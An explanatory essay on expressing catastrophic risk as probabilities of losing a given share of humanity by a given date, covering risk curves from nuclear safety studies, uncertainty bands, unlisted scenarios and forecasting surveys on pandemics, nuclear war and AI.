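# Stating catastrophic risk as probabilities of population loss over time

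## What a statement of catastrophic risk must specify

The simplest statement of catastrophic risk gives a p% chance that at least x% of humanity dies by year T, such as "there is a 5% chance that at least 10% of humanity dies by 2100". Researchers and governments make statements of this kind about nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and new technologies, partly because the form puts very different dangers on a single scale. The three numbers don't fully define the event, because two people can agree on p, x and T and still have different events in mind.

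### What the sentence leaves open

A statement of catastrophic risk must specify whether it refers to deaths or to net population decline. Suppose a plague kills 800 million of the world's eight billion people over twenty years, while births outnumber all other deaths by 70 million a year. The plague has killed a tenth of the original population, but the population has still grown by 600 million. Low birth rates can also shrink a population without any catastrophe. Published definitions differ on which quantity they use. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish body that studies global risks, restricted its 2015 report to events that could trigger the collapse of civilisation. According to Common Dreams' *This is How the World Ends* (2015), this meant a "drastic decrease in human population size" and in political, economic and social complexity, rather than a number of deaths.

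A statement of catastrophic risk must also specify the period over which deaths are counted. A famine that kills 0.5% of humanity a year for twenty years kills about a tenth of the people alive at its start, but only about 2.5% in any five years. The statement also needs a rule for events that cross the start or end of the forecast period. If a war begins in 2099 and its deaths pass 10% of humanity in 2102, forecasters need to know whether it counts as a catastrophe "by 2100". Organisers of forecasting tournaments must settle these points before anyone makes a forecast.

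The boundaries between events are also unclear. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) list disasters that they think killed more than 10 million people, including the two world wars, the Nazi genocides, the Spanish flu, and the deaths of native Americans from smallpox and other diseases after Europeans arrived. They add that the list could grow almost without end "depending on how various misfortunes and chronic conditions are individuated and classified". The Spanish flu overlapped with the First World War and the Nazi genocides with the Second, while the American epidemics lasted for generations. An analyst who merges such episodes will count fewer, larger events in the same history and will think a very large one more likely.

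The alternative is to add up the losses from every event in the window. If ten disasters each kill 1% of the people then alive, the worst event is a 1% loss, but the cumulative loss is nearly 10%. The first US Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment, which the Department of Homeland Security published in 2024, considered climate change both ways. In *Global Existential Risks*, Pielke quotes its finding that no published study had suggested a single event killing a quarter of the population, and that even cumulative losses over a century would be smaller than that.

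A forecast must also specify which causes it covers and which of their consequences it counts, since catastrophes set off other catastrophes. Bostrom and Cirkovic observe that in many kinds of disaster, much of the damage comes from second-order effects on social order, so a forecast for nuclear war has to specify whether it counts deaths from the famine afterwards. Forecasts for separate causes also can't simply be added together. If pandemics have a 3% chance of killing a tenth of humanity and nuclear war has a 2% chance of doing so over the same period, the chance that at least one of them does is at most 5%, and 4.94% if the two are independent. A forecast for all causes has to include the risk from dangers that nobody has listed.

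A statement of risk must also specify the start date for p and whether p is conditional. An estimate "by 2100" covers a century if made in 2000 but only 74 years if made in 2026. At a steady 0.05% a year, the shorter period lowers the probability from 4.9% to 3.6%. As an example of a conditional estimate, suppose there is a 20% chance that a tenth of humanity dies *if* two nuclear powers go to war. If the chance of that war is 5%, the chance that it happens and kills a tenth of humanity is 1%. Bostrom and Cirkovic describe their book's chapters on nanotechnology and artificial intelligence as studies of risks that arise if and when certain technologies do. Any probability from such a study must be multiplied by the chance that the technology arrives within the period covered.

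### One function behind the single forecasts

Suppose that a forecaster has settled all this: a start date, the causes, a counting span that opens when an event begins, and no conditions. The share lost in an event is then the fraction of the people alive at the start of the counting span who die in the event during it. (Dividing by the population at the start of the whole window would give odd results. In a growing world, an extinction late in the century could kill more people than were alive when the window opened.) Now define

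P(x, T) = the probability that the worst event up to year T kills at least share x.

"Worst" means the largest share of the population lost, and a window with no event counts as a loss of zero. For a given x and T, the function gives an exceedance probability, which is the chance of losing at least a share x within the window T.

Two consistency rules follow from the definition alone. P cannot rise as the threshold x rises, because every event that kills at least 10% of humanity also kills at least 1%. P also cannot fall as T moves later, because a catastrophe that has happened by 2050 has also happened by 2100. In practice P falls with x and rises with T, since it would stay flat only if losses of some size, or catastrophes in some years, were impossible.

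Varying x while T is fixed gives an exceedance curve, the same kind of curve as the risk curve of the engineers Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick. If T varies instead and x is fixed, the result is a cumulative probability that rises with time. A single forecast fixes both x and T, so it gives one point on the surface.

TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a page from an engineering textbook, builds a curve from two mutually exclusive accidents, one that kills 10 people with a probability of 1% a year and one that kills 100 with a probability of 0.1% a year. Both accidents kill at least 10 people, so the exceedance probability is 1.1% at 10 deaths and 0.1% at 100. The textbook, however, plots the probability of strictly *more* than n deaths, which is only 0.1% at n = 10. The difference between "at least" and "more than" hardly matters on a smooth curve, but it matters a good deal at the far end of a curve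 for humanity. No event can kill more than 100% of the living, so a curve that used "more than" would leave out extinction.

A risk figure is easy to misread when it is quoted without its threshold. Sandman (2016), in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, traces one such figure to the Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1% annual chance of human extinction in a model. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, wrote that the review had "suggested" this figure, called it an "estimate" in a full-page pull-quote, and inferred that an average person was over five times more likely to die through human extinction than in a car crash. *The Atlantic* based an article on the comparison before Cotton-Barratt and colleagues issued a correction.

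The comparison's main fault was to present an assumption as an estimate, but it also changed the threshold. Stern's figure was for human extinction, whereas the 2016 report was about events that kill a tenth of humanity. Sandman points out that the second must be more likely than the first, and takes this as a sign that the comparison was cautious. But the thresholds are not interchangeable, because they imply different risks to an individual. Everyone dies in an extinction, so a person's annual chance of dying in one equals the annual chance of the event, 0.1%, which is about ten times the 0.01% for car crashes. If the 0.1% had been for events that kill just a tenth of humanity, a typical person's chance would have been 0.01%, the same as for car crashes.

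### Thresholds in use

Bostrom and Cirkovic say that 10,000 deaths would be too few for a global catastrophe and that 10 million would be enough. They leave the range between these figures vague and see no need yet for a precise cut-off. Later readers have treated the upper figure as the threshold. For example, Baum's (2009) *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks* gives the definition as at least roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage.

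The usual alternative threshold is a tenth of humanity. ScienceAlert quotes the 2016 report as describing events that would kill about a tenth of the world's population "or have a comparable impact". The Global Challenges Foundation's *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* says that people have sometimes used 10%, but that a precise cut-off may not be possible or meaningful. It also includes events that would "kill or seriously harm" that many people. An event could seriously harm a tenth of humanity and kill very few, so the two wordings call for different probabilities. In *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026*, Orback (2026) introduces the foundation's current edition by naming five risks, without giving a number.

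American law doesn't set a numerical threshold either. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, applies to events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It requires a new report every ten years, so the assessors have to find a threshold elsewhere. In Pielke's extracts from the first assessment, they noted that there was no accepted threshold for the health effects of climate change and used one of 25% from an earlier report.

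| Definition | Deaths needed | Share of 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Cirkovic | 10 million suffices; 10,000 does not | about 0.1% |
| Global Challenges Foundation | over 800 million killed or seriously harmed | over 10% |
| Climate health threshold in the 2024 US assessment | 2 billion | 25% |
| "Existential risk" in the U.S. Code | everyone | 100% |
| "Global catastrophic risk" in the U.S. Code | no number | none |

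The first two rows differ by a factor of about 80, enough to change which historical events count as global catastrophes. The Spanish flu killed as many as one person in twenty, and the Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian perhaps one in six each, according to a HuffPost article on the 2016 report. Bostrom and Cirkovic include the flu in their list, which they call very partial. But the flu falls short of the 10% threshold, and Sandman counts only two events in history that reach it, both pandemics. People who disagree about whether global catastrophes are common or almost unknown may therefore agree on the facts and differ only in their definitions.

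A vague definition of catastrophe does little harm when choosing chapters for a book, but the probability P(x, T) has no value until the population loss x is specified. Forecasters don't have to choose a single threshold, because 0.1%, 10%, 25% and 100% are all possible values of x and they can give a probability for each.

P(x, T) measures deaths, so it can give the probability of an existential catastrophe only under some definitions. The American statute equates existential risk with the potential for human extinction, while Bostrom and Cirkovic also include a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys definitions based on lost expected value or lost potential. A permanent worldwide tyranny might meet such a definition with few deaths, and a plague that killed half of humanity might not meet it if the survivors recovered.

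### From annual rates to longer windows

Some sources give risk per year and others per century. To convert one into the other an analyst needs the hazard rate, the probability of the event per year given that it has not yet happened. Let p now stand for that annual rate. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − p. If the rate stays constant, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)^n, and the cumulative probability is therefore

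1 − (1 − p)^n.

Multiplying the annual probability p by the number of years n reasonably approximates the cumulative probability while the product is small. At 0.2% a year, it gives 20% for a century, close to the correct 18.1%. For a thousand years it gives an impossible 200%, when the correct figure is 86.5%. The exact formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, can also be used to find the annual rate from a cumulative probability. For example, a 5% chance over a century corresponds to a constant rate of about 0.051% a year.

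Natural scientists and insurers often prefer the return period, which is the average time between events of at least a given size and the inverse of their annual frequency. A rate of 0.2% a year is a return period of 500 years. Because this is only an average, the chance of at least one such event in any 500 years is about 63%. Turning a past frequency into a probability for next year requires further assumptions. For asteroid impacts that come once per thousand years on average, Bostrom and Cirkovic accept a probability of about 0.1% for the coming year, provided that the record is long and shows no trend or periodicity, and that nobody has more specific information.

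Even careful writers make mistakes with the vocabulary of return periods. In *Climate Shock*, Wagner described a large asteroid strike as a "1-in-1,000-year event" and translated this into a 10% chance each century. His published correction puts the chance at 0.1% each century, which is 100 times lower and corresponds to a return period of roughly 100,000 years. Stating the probability with its time window ("0.1% per century") would have prevented the mistake.

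As an invented example, suppose that the hazard rate stays constant at 0.2% a year for losses of at least 1% of humanity, 0.05% for losses of at least 10%, and 0.002% for extinction.

| Share lost, at least | Annual rate | Return period | Probability over 10 years | Probability over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 500 years | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 10% | 0.05% | 2,000 years | 0.5% | 4.9% |
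| 100% | 0.002% | 50,000 years | 0.02% | 0.2% |

The probabilities fall down each column and rise from the ten-year column to the hundred-year column, as the consistency rules require. The last column gives three points on an exceedance curve. A forecast such as "a 0.2% chance of extinction this century" gives only one cell of the table, and readers cannot calculate the 18.1% from it.

Subtracting the probabilities for two thresholds gives the probability that the worst loss falls between them. The probability that the century's worst event kills at least 1% but less than 10% of humanity is 18.1% minus 4.9%, or about 13.3% using unrounded figures. The same subtraction gives about 4.7% for a worst loss of at least 10% but short of extinction. With 0.2% for extinction and 81.9% for no loss as large as 1%, the four cases add up to 100%, apart from rounding. The probability that at least one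 event kills between 1% and 10%, whether or not it is the century's worst, is slightly higher, at about 13.9% if events occur independently. It is higher because some centuries have both an event of this size and a larger one.

The figures for longer windows all assume a constant hazard rate, which is doubtful for many risks. Bostrom and Cirkovic expected the danger of nuclear terrorism to change as weapons technology and fissile material spread, and they placed the catastrophic risk from climate change many decades or even centuries ahead. If the rate for losses of at least 10% is 0.01% a year for the first fifty years and 0.09% a year for the next fifty, the century's total is still 4.9%, as in the table, but the probability over the first ten years is 0.1%. A reader who used the formula to scale the century forecast down to a decade would get 0.5%, overstating the near-term risk fivefold.

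## The case for reporting the whole curve of losses

Many risk analysts think that no single number, however carefully defined, can convey a risk. Their argument comes from nuclear engineering, where the worst accidents have happened rarely or never, so analysts cannot simply count them. In 1957 an American government study, WASH-740, estimated an upper limit on the harm from a large reactor accident but gave no probability, so readers could not judge how much weight to give that worst case. According to *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the study gave no probability because people did not then think it possible to estimate one.

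### From Farmer's line to WASH-1400

In 1967 the British safety engineer F. R. Farmer proposed a maximum frequency for each size of radioactive release. Beattie (1975) describes the proposal as a "release frequency limit line".

Munera and Yadigaroglu (1986) showed that the line is a probability density, although it looks like an exceedance curve. A density gives the frequency of releases near a given size, per unit of size, whereas an exceedance curve gives the total frequency of all releases at least that large. The two can differ greatly. If the density at size x is 1/x² a year, the exceedance frequency is 1/x, so for a release of 1,000 units the density is one in a million and the exceedance frequency is one in a thousand.

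In 1975, eight years after Farmer's proposal, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published full curves of deaths in its *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400. Earlier estimates of accident probabilities had varied widely. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, an official named Hanauer wondered before the work began, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Sixty people worked on it for three years under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT.

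Rasmussen's team had no core melts to count, so they estimated the risk from failures of a reactor's parts. They used event trees, which start from an initial failure and branch according to whether each safety system then works, and fault trees, which trace a system's failure back to the failures of pumps, valves and operators that could cause it. The team had data on many of these smaller failures. They combined possible releases of radioactivity with weather and population records to get 140,000 cases, and calculated the harm to health in each. They estimated that one reactor had about a 1 in 3 million chance per year of an accident that killed at least 10 people, and a 1 in 100 million chance per year of one that killed at least 1,000.

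The team then set a hundred reactors beside the hazards that Americans already lived with. These are some of their figures for the average time between events:

| Type of event | At least 100 deaths | At least 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Air crash | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| Fire | 7 years | 200 years |
| Hurricane | 5 years | 25 years |
| Earthquake | 20 years | 50 years |
| Accident at any of 100 reactors | 100,000 years | 1,000,000 years |

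Air crashes that kill at least 100 people are ten times as frequent as earthquakes that do. At a threshold of 1,000 deaths, however, earthquakes are forty times as frequent. If an analyst reported only one threshold, that choice would determine which hazard looked worse, and readers would have no way of knowing it.

The curves counted only deaths soon after an accident, so they left out later cancers. For an accident with a probability of one in a million per reactor per year, the team expected about 170 additional cancers a year, most of them within a few decades.

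### The complaint about uncertainty

The study met fierce criticism, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a review group under H. W. Lewis that included both critics and defenders. The group thought the method sound and wanted the commission to use it more widely, but could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. Its main complaint was that the error bounds were, in general, "greatly understated". Rasmussen's team had put the uncertainty in their probabilities at a factor of 5 in either direction. The group was sure that this was too small but did not offer a replacement.

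One calculation shows how the bounds came to be so narrow. Rasmussen's team needed the probability that three adjacent control rods, which shut the reactor down, would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 demands. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail once in a trillion demands. If one failure in a hundred also disabled the other two rods, all three would fail once in a million demands. The team took the geometric mean of these two figures, one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, roughly 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". The two models differed by a factor of a million, but the rest of the calculation used a single figure that didn't show that difference.

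The reviewers also pointed out that the team had studied only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without estimating the additional uncertainty. Where data were this limited, they preferred upper and lower bounds to a single estimate, and they wanted analysts to carry the uncertainty through every later step.

Even the study's defenders accepted some of the criticism of its stated uncertainty. Lewis said in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, replied that the bounds were "perhaps understated" but not necessarily "greatly" so, according to *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981). Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the study had most likely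 overstated the mean risk by a factor of 12, but judged the error bars too small by a factor of 13.

These corrections are large, but they matter more for some uses of the curves than for others. Rasmussen's team reported that other hazards were about 10,000 times more likely than reactors to cause large numbers of deaths, and a tenfold error would not change that ranking. The same error would matter a good deal to anyone who quoted the probability of a meltdown as a fact. Lewis and colleagues likewise thought the study was more successful at estimating the relative importance of different accidents than their absolute probabilities. Despite the dispute, probabilistic risk assessment now has a major role in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulation, and the Commission describes WASH-1400 as the method's first full-scope use.

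### Building one curve from a list of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, turned this practice into a definition. They start with three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? The answers form a list of triplets,

(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ),

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage. The whole list is the risk. Each scenario is really a category (a "pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes), and the categories must not overlap, or the analyst will count some events twice.

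To draw the curve, the analyst sorts the scenarios from least to most damaging and adds up the probabilities from the bottom of the list. The exceedance probability for damage xᵢ is therefore

Pᵢ = pᵢ + pᵢ₊₁ + … + p_N,

where N is the number of scenarios, since worse events also count towards the lower thresholds.

In this invented example, an analyst lists only four catastrophes, which kill 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50% of the people alive. Their annual frequencies are 1 in 100, 2 in 1,000, 3 in 10,000 and 2 in 100,000. Each entry in the exceedance column adds the row's own frequency to those of all the rows below it, so the bottom entry is 0.00002 and the one above is 0.00002 + 0.0003 = 0.00032. The last column assumes that the rates stay constant for a century.

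| Share lost | Annual frequency | Annual frequency of at least this loss | Return period | Probability over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.01232 | 81 years | 71% |
| 1% | 0.002 | 0.00232 | 431 years | 21% |
| 10% | 0.0003 | 0.00032 | 3,125 years | 3.1% |
| 50% | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 50,000 years | 0.2% |

When plotted, these four points form a staircase. The frequency of losing at least 5% is the same as for 10%, because no scenario on the list has a loss in between. Kaplan and Garrick regard the steps as an approximation to a continuous reality and draw a smooth curve through them. That is reasonable, but the curve adds detail that isn't in the analyst's list. The frequency falls by a factor of seven between 1% and 10%, and the four scenarios don't determine where in that range the frequency of losing at least 3% lies.

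Multiplying each loss by its frequency and adding the results gives a single number, the area under the staircase. Here it is an average loss of 0.007% of humanity a year, or about 560,000 deaths in a population of eight billion. But the average would be the same in a world whose only danger kills 0.1% of humanity about every 14 years, or in one whose only danger kills half of humanity about once in 7,000 years. For this reason Kaplan and Garrick reject the common definition of risk as probability *times* consequence and prefer probability *and* consequence. A single number, they write, "is not a big enough concept to communicate the idea of risk". They also draw the curves of two designs, which cross as the figures for air crashes and earthquakes do, and note that neither risk is simply the larger.

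The same method works for more than one kind of damage, but the curve becomes a surface. Kaplan and Garrick give a table for a train carrying spent nuclear fuel for 1,000 miles, with the number of people exposed on one axis and the radiation dose on the other. The probability that at least one person receives at least 1 millirem (the lowest dose in the table) is about 1 in 85,000 per shipment. The probability that at least 1,000 people receive at least 10,000 millirem is about 1 in 1.4 million. A threshold such as the Global Challenges Foundation's, which covers people "killed or seriously harmed", would be easier to interpret on a surface with deaths on one axis and injuries on the other.

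### From one curve to a family

Kaplan and Garrick noticed that whenever an analyst presents a risk curve, somebody asks how confident the analyst is in it. They cite Lewis's criticism of WASH-1400 as an example. The question is awkward because the probabilities on the curve already express the analyst's confidence, and it is unclear what confidence in that confidence would mean.

They address this by separating frequency from probability. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, even imaginary ones, while a probability is a degree of belief. For example, a person can give the chance of heads on the next coin toss as one number. If asked what share of the next 10,000 tosses will be heads, the same person has to spread belief over a range of possible shares.

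Now imagine repeating a course of action a great many times and recording how often each scenario occurs. The results would be a set of frequencies φᵢ, and they would fix a single exceedance curve. Nobody has done the experiment, so the analyst states a distribution of belief for each frequency, and the triplet becomes

(sᵢ, pᵢ(φᵢ), xᵢ),

where pᵢ(φᵢ) says how plausible each value of the frequency is. Every possible set of frequencies gives a different curve. At each level of damage, the analyst finds the frequency that has a 10% chance of being high enough, then the one with a 50% chance, then 90%, and joins the points for each percentage. The result is a family of curves, each a percentile of belief about frequency.

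Suppose the analyst in the example is unsure only about the frequency of the scenario that kills 10% of humanity. The analyst's belief about that frequency follows a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the frequency has a bell curve. (Rasmussen's team used this shape almost everywhere.) The median is 2 in 10,000, and the analyst is 80% confident that the frequency lies between about 0.6 and 6.3 in 10,000. The mean is still 3 in 10,000.

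| Share lost, at least | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01208 | 0.01222 | 0.01232 | 0.01265 |
| 1% | 0.00208 | 0.00222 | 0.00232 | 0.00265 |
| 10% | 0.00008 | 0.00022 | 0.00032 | 0.00065 |
| 50% | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

The 90th-percentile curve gives a frequency for each size of loss. For a loss of at least 10% of humanity, it gives 0.00065 per year, so the analyst is 90% confident that such losses occur no more often than 6.5 times in 10,000 years. The 90% is the analyst's confidence in that limit, not the chance that such a loss will happen or the share of catastrophes that are smaller. Losses of this size are rare on every curve in the family.

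The band is widest at the uncertain scenario's severity. At a 10% loss, the upper curve is about eight times as high as the lower one, but at 1% it is only 27% higher, because a more common scenario with a known frequency makes up most of the total. At 50% the band has no width, because uncertainty about a scenario affects the curve only at that scenario's severity and below. A band at the far end can therefore come only from uncertainty about the worst scenarios, for which evidence is usually scarcest. If the analyst gives those scenarios fixed frequencies for lack of better estimates, the curve will misleadingly look most certain there.

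When several frequencies are uncertain, the analyst can't add their 90th percentiles to get the 90th percentile of the total. Independent frequencies are unlikely all to be near the top of their ranges together, so the sum would usually be too high. Kaplan and Garrick instead combine the whole distributions, step by step from the bottom of the list. Each percentile also applies to only one level of damage at a time. With several uncertain scenarios, an analyst may be 90% confident that the true curve lies below the upper curve at a 1% loss, and 90% confident that it does at a 10% loss, but less than 90% confident that it does at both.

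The family of curves still gives a single curve for those who need one. Kaplan and Garrick point out that the mean frequency at each level of damage is the probability from their first definition, so the 0.00032 in the original table reappears in the mean column here. The median is about a third lower. WASH-1400 gave medians, and Lewis and colleagues say that some readers mistook them for means and so thought the study's predicted failure rates were lower than they were.

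### The scenarios that nobody has listed

A critic can accept all of this and still distrust the result, because the list of scenarios is open-ended. Rasmussen's team conceded that they could not prove they had included every accident, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the overall risk. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and human error contributed as little as the study claimed. They also disagreed among themselves about how much risk unlisted accidents might add. Some thought these would multiply the risk by a small factor at most, while others had "a nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could establish.

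Kaplan and Garrick accept that every list is incomplete, and they make two replies. The first is that incompleteness can't count against one option in particular. If someone rejects nuclear power because its risk analysis is incomplete, the analysis of whatever replaces it will be incomplete too.

This is right only if the missing scenarios add a similar amount of risk to every option. A century of experience with coal leaves less room for surprises than a decade with a new technology, so omitting scenarios can favour the new technology. The reply also assumes that somebody is choosing between options. A forecast of a 3% chance that a catastrophe will kill a tenth of humanity this century is an absolute claim, and if it omits scenarios, the probability is too low whatever the alternatives are.

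Their second reply is to add an "other" category to the list for everything that nobody has thought of. The analyst then has to give it a frequency. Kaplan and Garrick argue that some evidence is always available, since nothing in this category has happened yet (otherwise it would be on the list under its own name). To apply Bayes' theorem to this evidence, the analyst starts with a prior belief about the frequency, multiplies the weight on each possible value by the probability of seeing no such event in the years of experience so far, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. High frequencies lose weight because they make it unlikely that no such event would have happened by now.

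The method is sound, but with a short record the answer depends mostly on the prior. Suppose two analysts both think that the annual frequency of unlisted catastrophes that would each kill at least 10% of humanity is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The first gives the two values equal weight, while the second gives the higher one only 1%. They then observe a century with no such event.

| | First analyst | Second analyst |
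|---|---|---|
| Weight on 1 in 100, before | 50% | 1% |
| Weight on 1 in 100, after | 27% | 0.4% |
| Mean annual frequency, after | 0.0028 | 0.00014 |

Both analysts applied the theorem correctly to the same evidence, but their answers differ by a factor of 20. The first analyst's estimate for "other" is nearly nine times the combined frequency of all the listed losses of at least 10% in the earlier example (0.00032 a year), while the second's is less than half that frequency. After a thousand years without an event in this category, their estimates would be almost identical. The "other" category therefore works better for natural dangers, which people have always faced, than for dangers from technologies a few decades old.

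The reactors had the same problem. Lewis and colleagues counted some 300 reactor-years of commercial operation of the largest reactors without a core melt. Even if the true rate had been 1 in 100 per reactor-year, there would have been about a 5% chance of seeing no melts. Rasmussen's team had estimated 1 in 20,000. To make the "other" category that small, an analyst would have had to get nearly all of the reduction from a prior. Kaplan and Garrick could at least pool the records of many similar plants, whereas analysts of risks to humanity can observe only one world.

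The reply is also incomplete, because a triplet needs a level of damage as well as a frequency, and an empty record provides no direct evidence of how many people an unimagined event would kill. The analyst must spread the "other" category across the curve by judgment or give it a separate frequency for each threshold. The extra line is still worth including because it lets the two analysts see that they disagree about unlisted dangers, and by how much, whereas a curve built only from named scenarios implicitly gives those dangers a frequency of zero.

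### Curves for pandemics and other global catastrophes

For some catastrophes, analysts can generate the scenarios by simulation instead of listing them by hand. To build a curve for pandemics, a modeller draws a new pathogen at random, along with its place of origin, how easily it spreads and how often it kills. The modeller then simulates the outbreak's spread through the world's population and records the deaths. After repeating this for, say, 100,000 simulated years, the modeller counts the years in which at least a given share of humanity dies, for each share on the curve. If at least 0.1% dies in 250 of those years and at least 10% dies in four, the annual exceedance probabilities are 0.25% and 0.004%. This is the same cumulative count as in the four-scenario table, but with thousands of scenarios.

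A simulation involves two kinds of uncertainty. The four worst years are a small sample, and another run might produce two or eight. The modeller can reduce this sampling error by running the model for longer. The assumption about how often dangerous pathogens appear may also be wrong, and a longer run does not correct that. To show this second uncertainty, the modeller has to draw many sets of assumptions and rerun the whole simulation for each. A thousand sets give a thousand curves, and the 90th percentile across them at each share lost is a point on Kaplan and Garrick's upper curve. A published band around a simulated curve may reflect either source of error, and sampling error is usually the less important.

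Simulation doesn't remove the need for an "other" category either. A model that draws its pathogens from known families of viruses will never produce an engineered one, however many years it simulates.

Garrick later turned to global catastrophes and edited the proceedings of a colloquium on them. The volume includes *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (2018), in which Baum and Barrett propose a single study of all such risks to assess how large each one is and how much each possible action would reduce it. They also argue against considering only extinction. A catastrophe that kills 99% of humanity could be nearly as bad as extinction if the survivors never recover, and they think that even much smaller losses could have permanent effects. An analyst who agrees has reason to report the middle of the curve as well as its end.

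Their formula for comparing actions nevertheless uses only one point on the curve. It divides the reduction in the probability of global catastrophe by the cost of the action, then multiplies the result by a severity, X, that is the same for every catastrophe. Suppose one programme halves the frequency of the 10% scenario in the earlier example, and another, at the same cost, halves the frequency of the 50% scenario. With a threshold of 10%, the first programme is 15 times as valuable under the formula because it prevents 15 times as many catastrophes, but it prevents only three times as many deaths on average. Baum and Barrett acknowledge that X ignores differences in severity and that a complete analysis would have to include them.

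## The case for probabilities at fixed death tolls and dates

Researchers who survey panels usually ask how likely it is that a catastrophe will kill at least a stated share of humanity by a stated date, rather than asking for a whole curve. They may repeat the question for a second threshold and a few more dates. Each answer gives one point on the surface P(x, T). Researchers accept the gaps between points because a well-worded question eventually has a definite answer, and because they can compare answers between people and from year to year.

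In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, argues that policymakers already rely on such forecasts without stating them. A legislature that holds hearings on AI assumes that the risk is large enough to matter, but participants rarely give a figure. Once a panel's figures are public, a critic can say that they are far too high and explain why. Karger's model is the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists have regularly stated their expectations of inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. He says that nobody yet knows how best to elicit very low probabilities, and that the figures for catastrophes may be too high or too low.

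### Wording the question

Karger's institute defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period by the end of that period. This settles several of the ambiguities in a simple forecast of deaths by 2100. Births can't offset deaths, because only people alive at the start are counted, and a steady famine that takes twenty years to kill a tenth of humanity doesn't qualify as a catastrophe.

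Ordinary deaths still make the threshold ambiguous. About 60 million people die each year, which adds up to nearly 4% of the world's population over five years. If a forecaster counted every death, a disaster that killed about another 6% would meet the threshold. The organisers ask about a "catastrophe", so they presumably mean only the deaths it causes, but whoever judged the outcome would then have to estimate how many people would have died anyway.

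Metaculus, a website where volunteers post forecasts, avoids that estimate by using total population. Its main question is whether the human population will fall by at least 10% within five years at some point before 2100. A judge could settle this from ordinary population statistics, but the threshold is harder to reach. The population still grows by about 70 million a year, so a plague spread over five years would have to kill about 14% of humanity to leave the total 10% lower. Later in the century, if births fall below ordinary deaths, a smaller plague would be enough. An event could therefore easily meet one of the two definitions but not the other.

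### Three death tolls in 2008

An early exercise of this kind took place at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom circulated an informal survey among the participants, asking for the chance that each of several dangers would kill at least one million people, kill at least one billion, or cause human extinction before 2100. These are some of the median answers:

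| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

Each row is a three-point exceedance curve. Participants thought a natural pandemic was twice as likely as an engineered one to kill a million people, but half as likely to kill a billion and 40 times less likely to kill everyone. The ranking of the two risks therefore depends on the death toll chosen. In the last row, the median probability is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction. If these were one person's estimates, they would imply that an AI catastrophe that killed a billion people would almost certainly kill everyone.

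The participants also put the chance of extinction from all causes at 19%. They were a small group who had chosen to attend a conference on the subject, so their answers are weak evidence about the true probabilities.

The survey's wording had problems that became obvious only later. It counted deaths from the single biggest event for pandemics, but from all events combined for nuclear war. It also required each death toll to be assigned a cause. Covid-19 passed a million recorded deaths in 2020, but someone judging the forecasts would have to settle the dispute over the virus's origin before knowing which row of the table it belongs in. Finally, a fixed number of deaths is a shrinking share of a growing population. One billion people were about 15% of humanity in 2008 and would be 10% of a population of ten billion.

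### A chain of questions on Metaculus

Metaculus reaches the largest losses in steps. One question asks whether the population will fall by 10%, another asks what the cause will be if it does, and a third asks whether a catastrophe from that cause will go on to reduce the population by 95%. Multiplying the answers gives the probability of the extreme loss. In the early 2020s the community's forecasts implied a 32% chance of a 10% loss by 2100, a 30% chance that AI would be the cause if one happened, and a 75% chance that such an AI catastrophe would reach 95%. The product is

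0.32 × 0.30 × 0.75 = 7.2%.

The chain of probabilities is attractive because no forecaster has to choose between 0.1% and 0.01%. Each probability in the chain is of a familiar size, and a reader who rejects the result can say which one is wrong.

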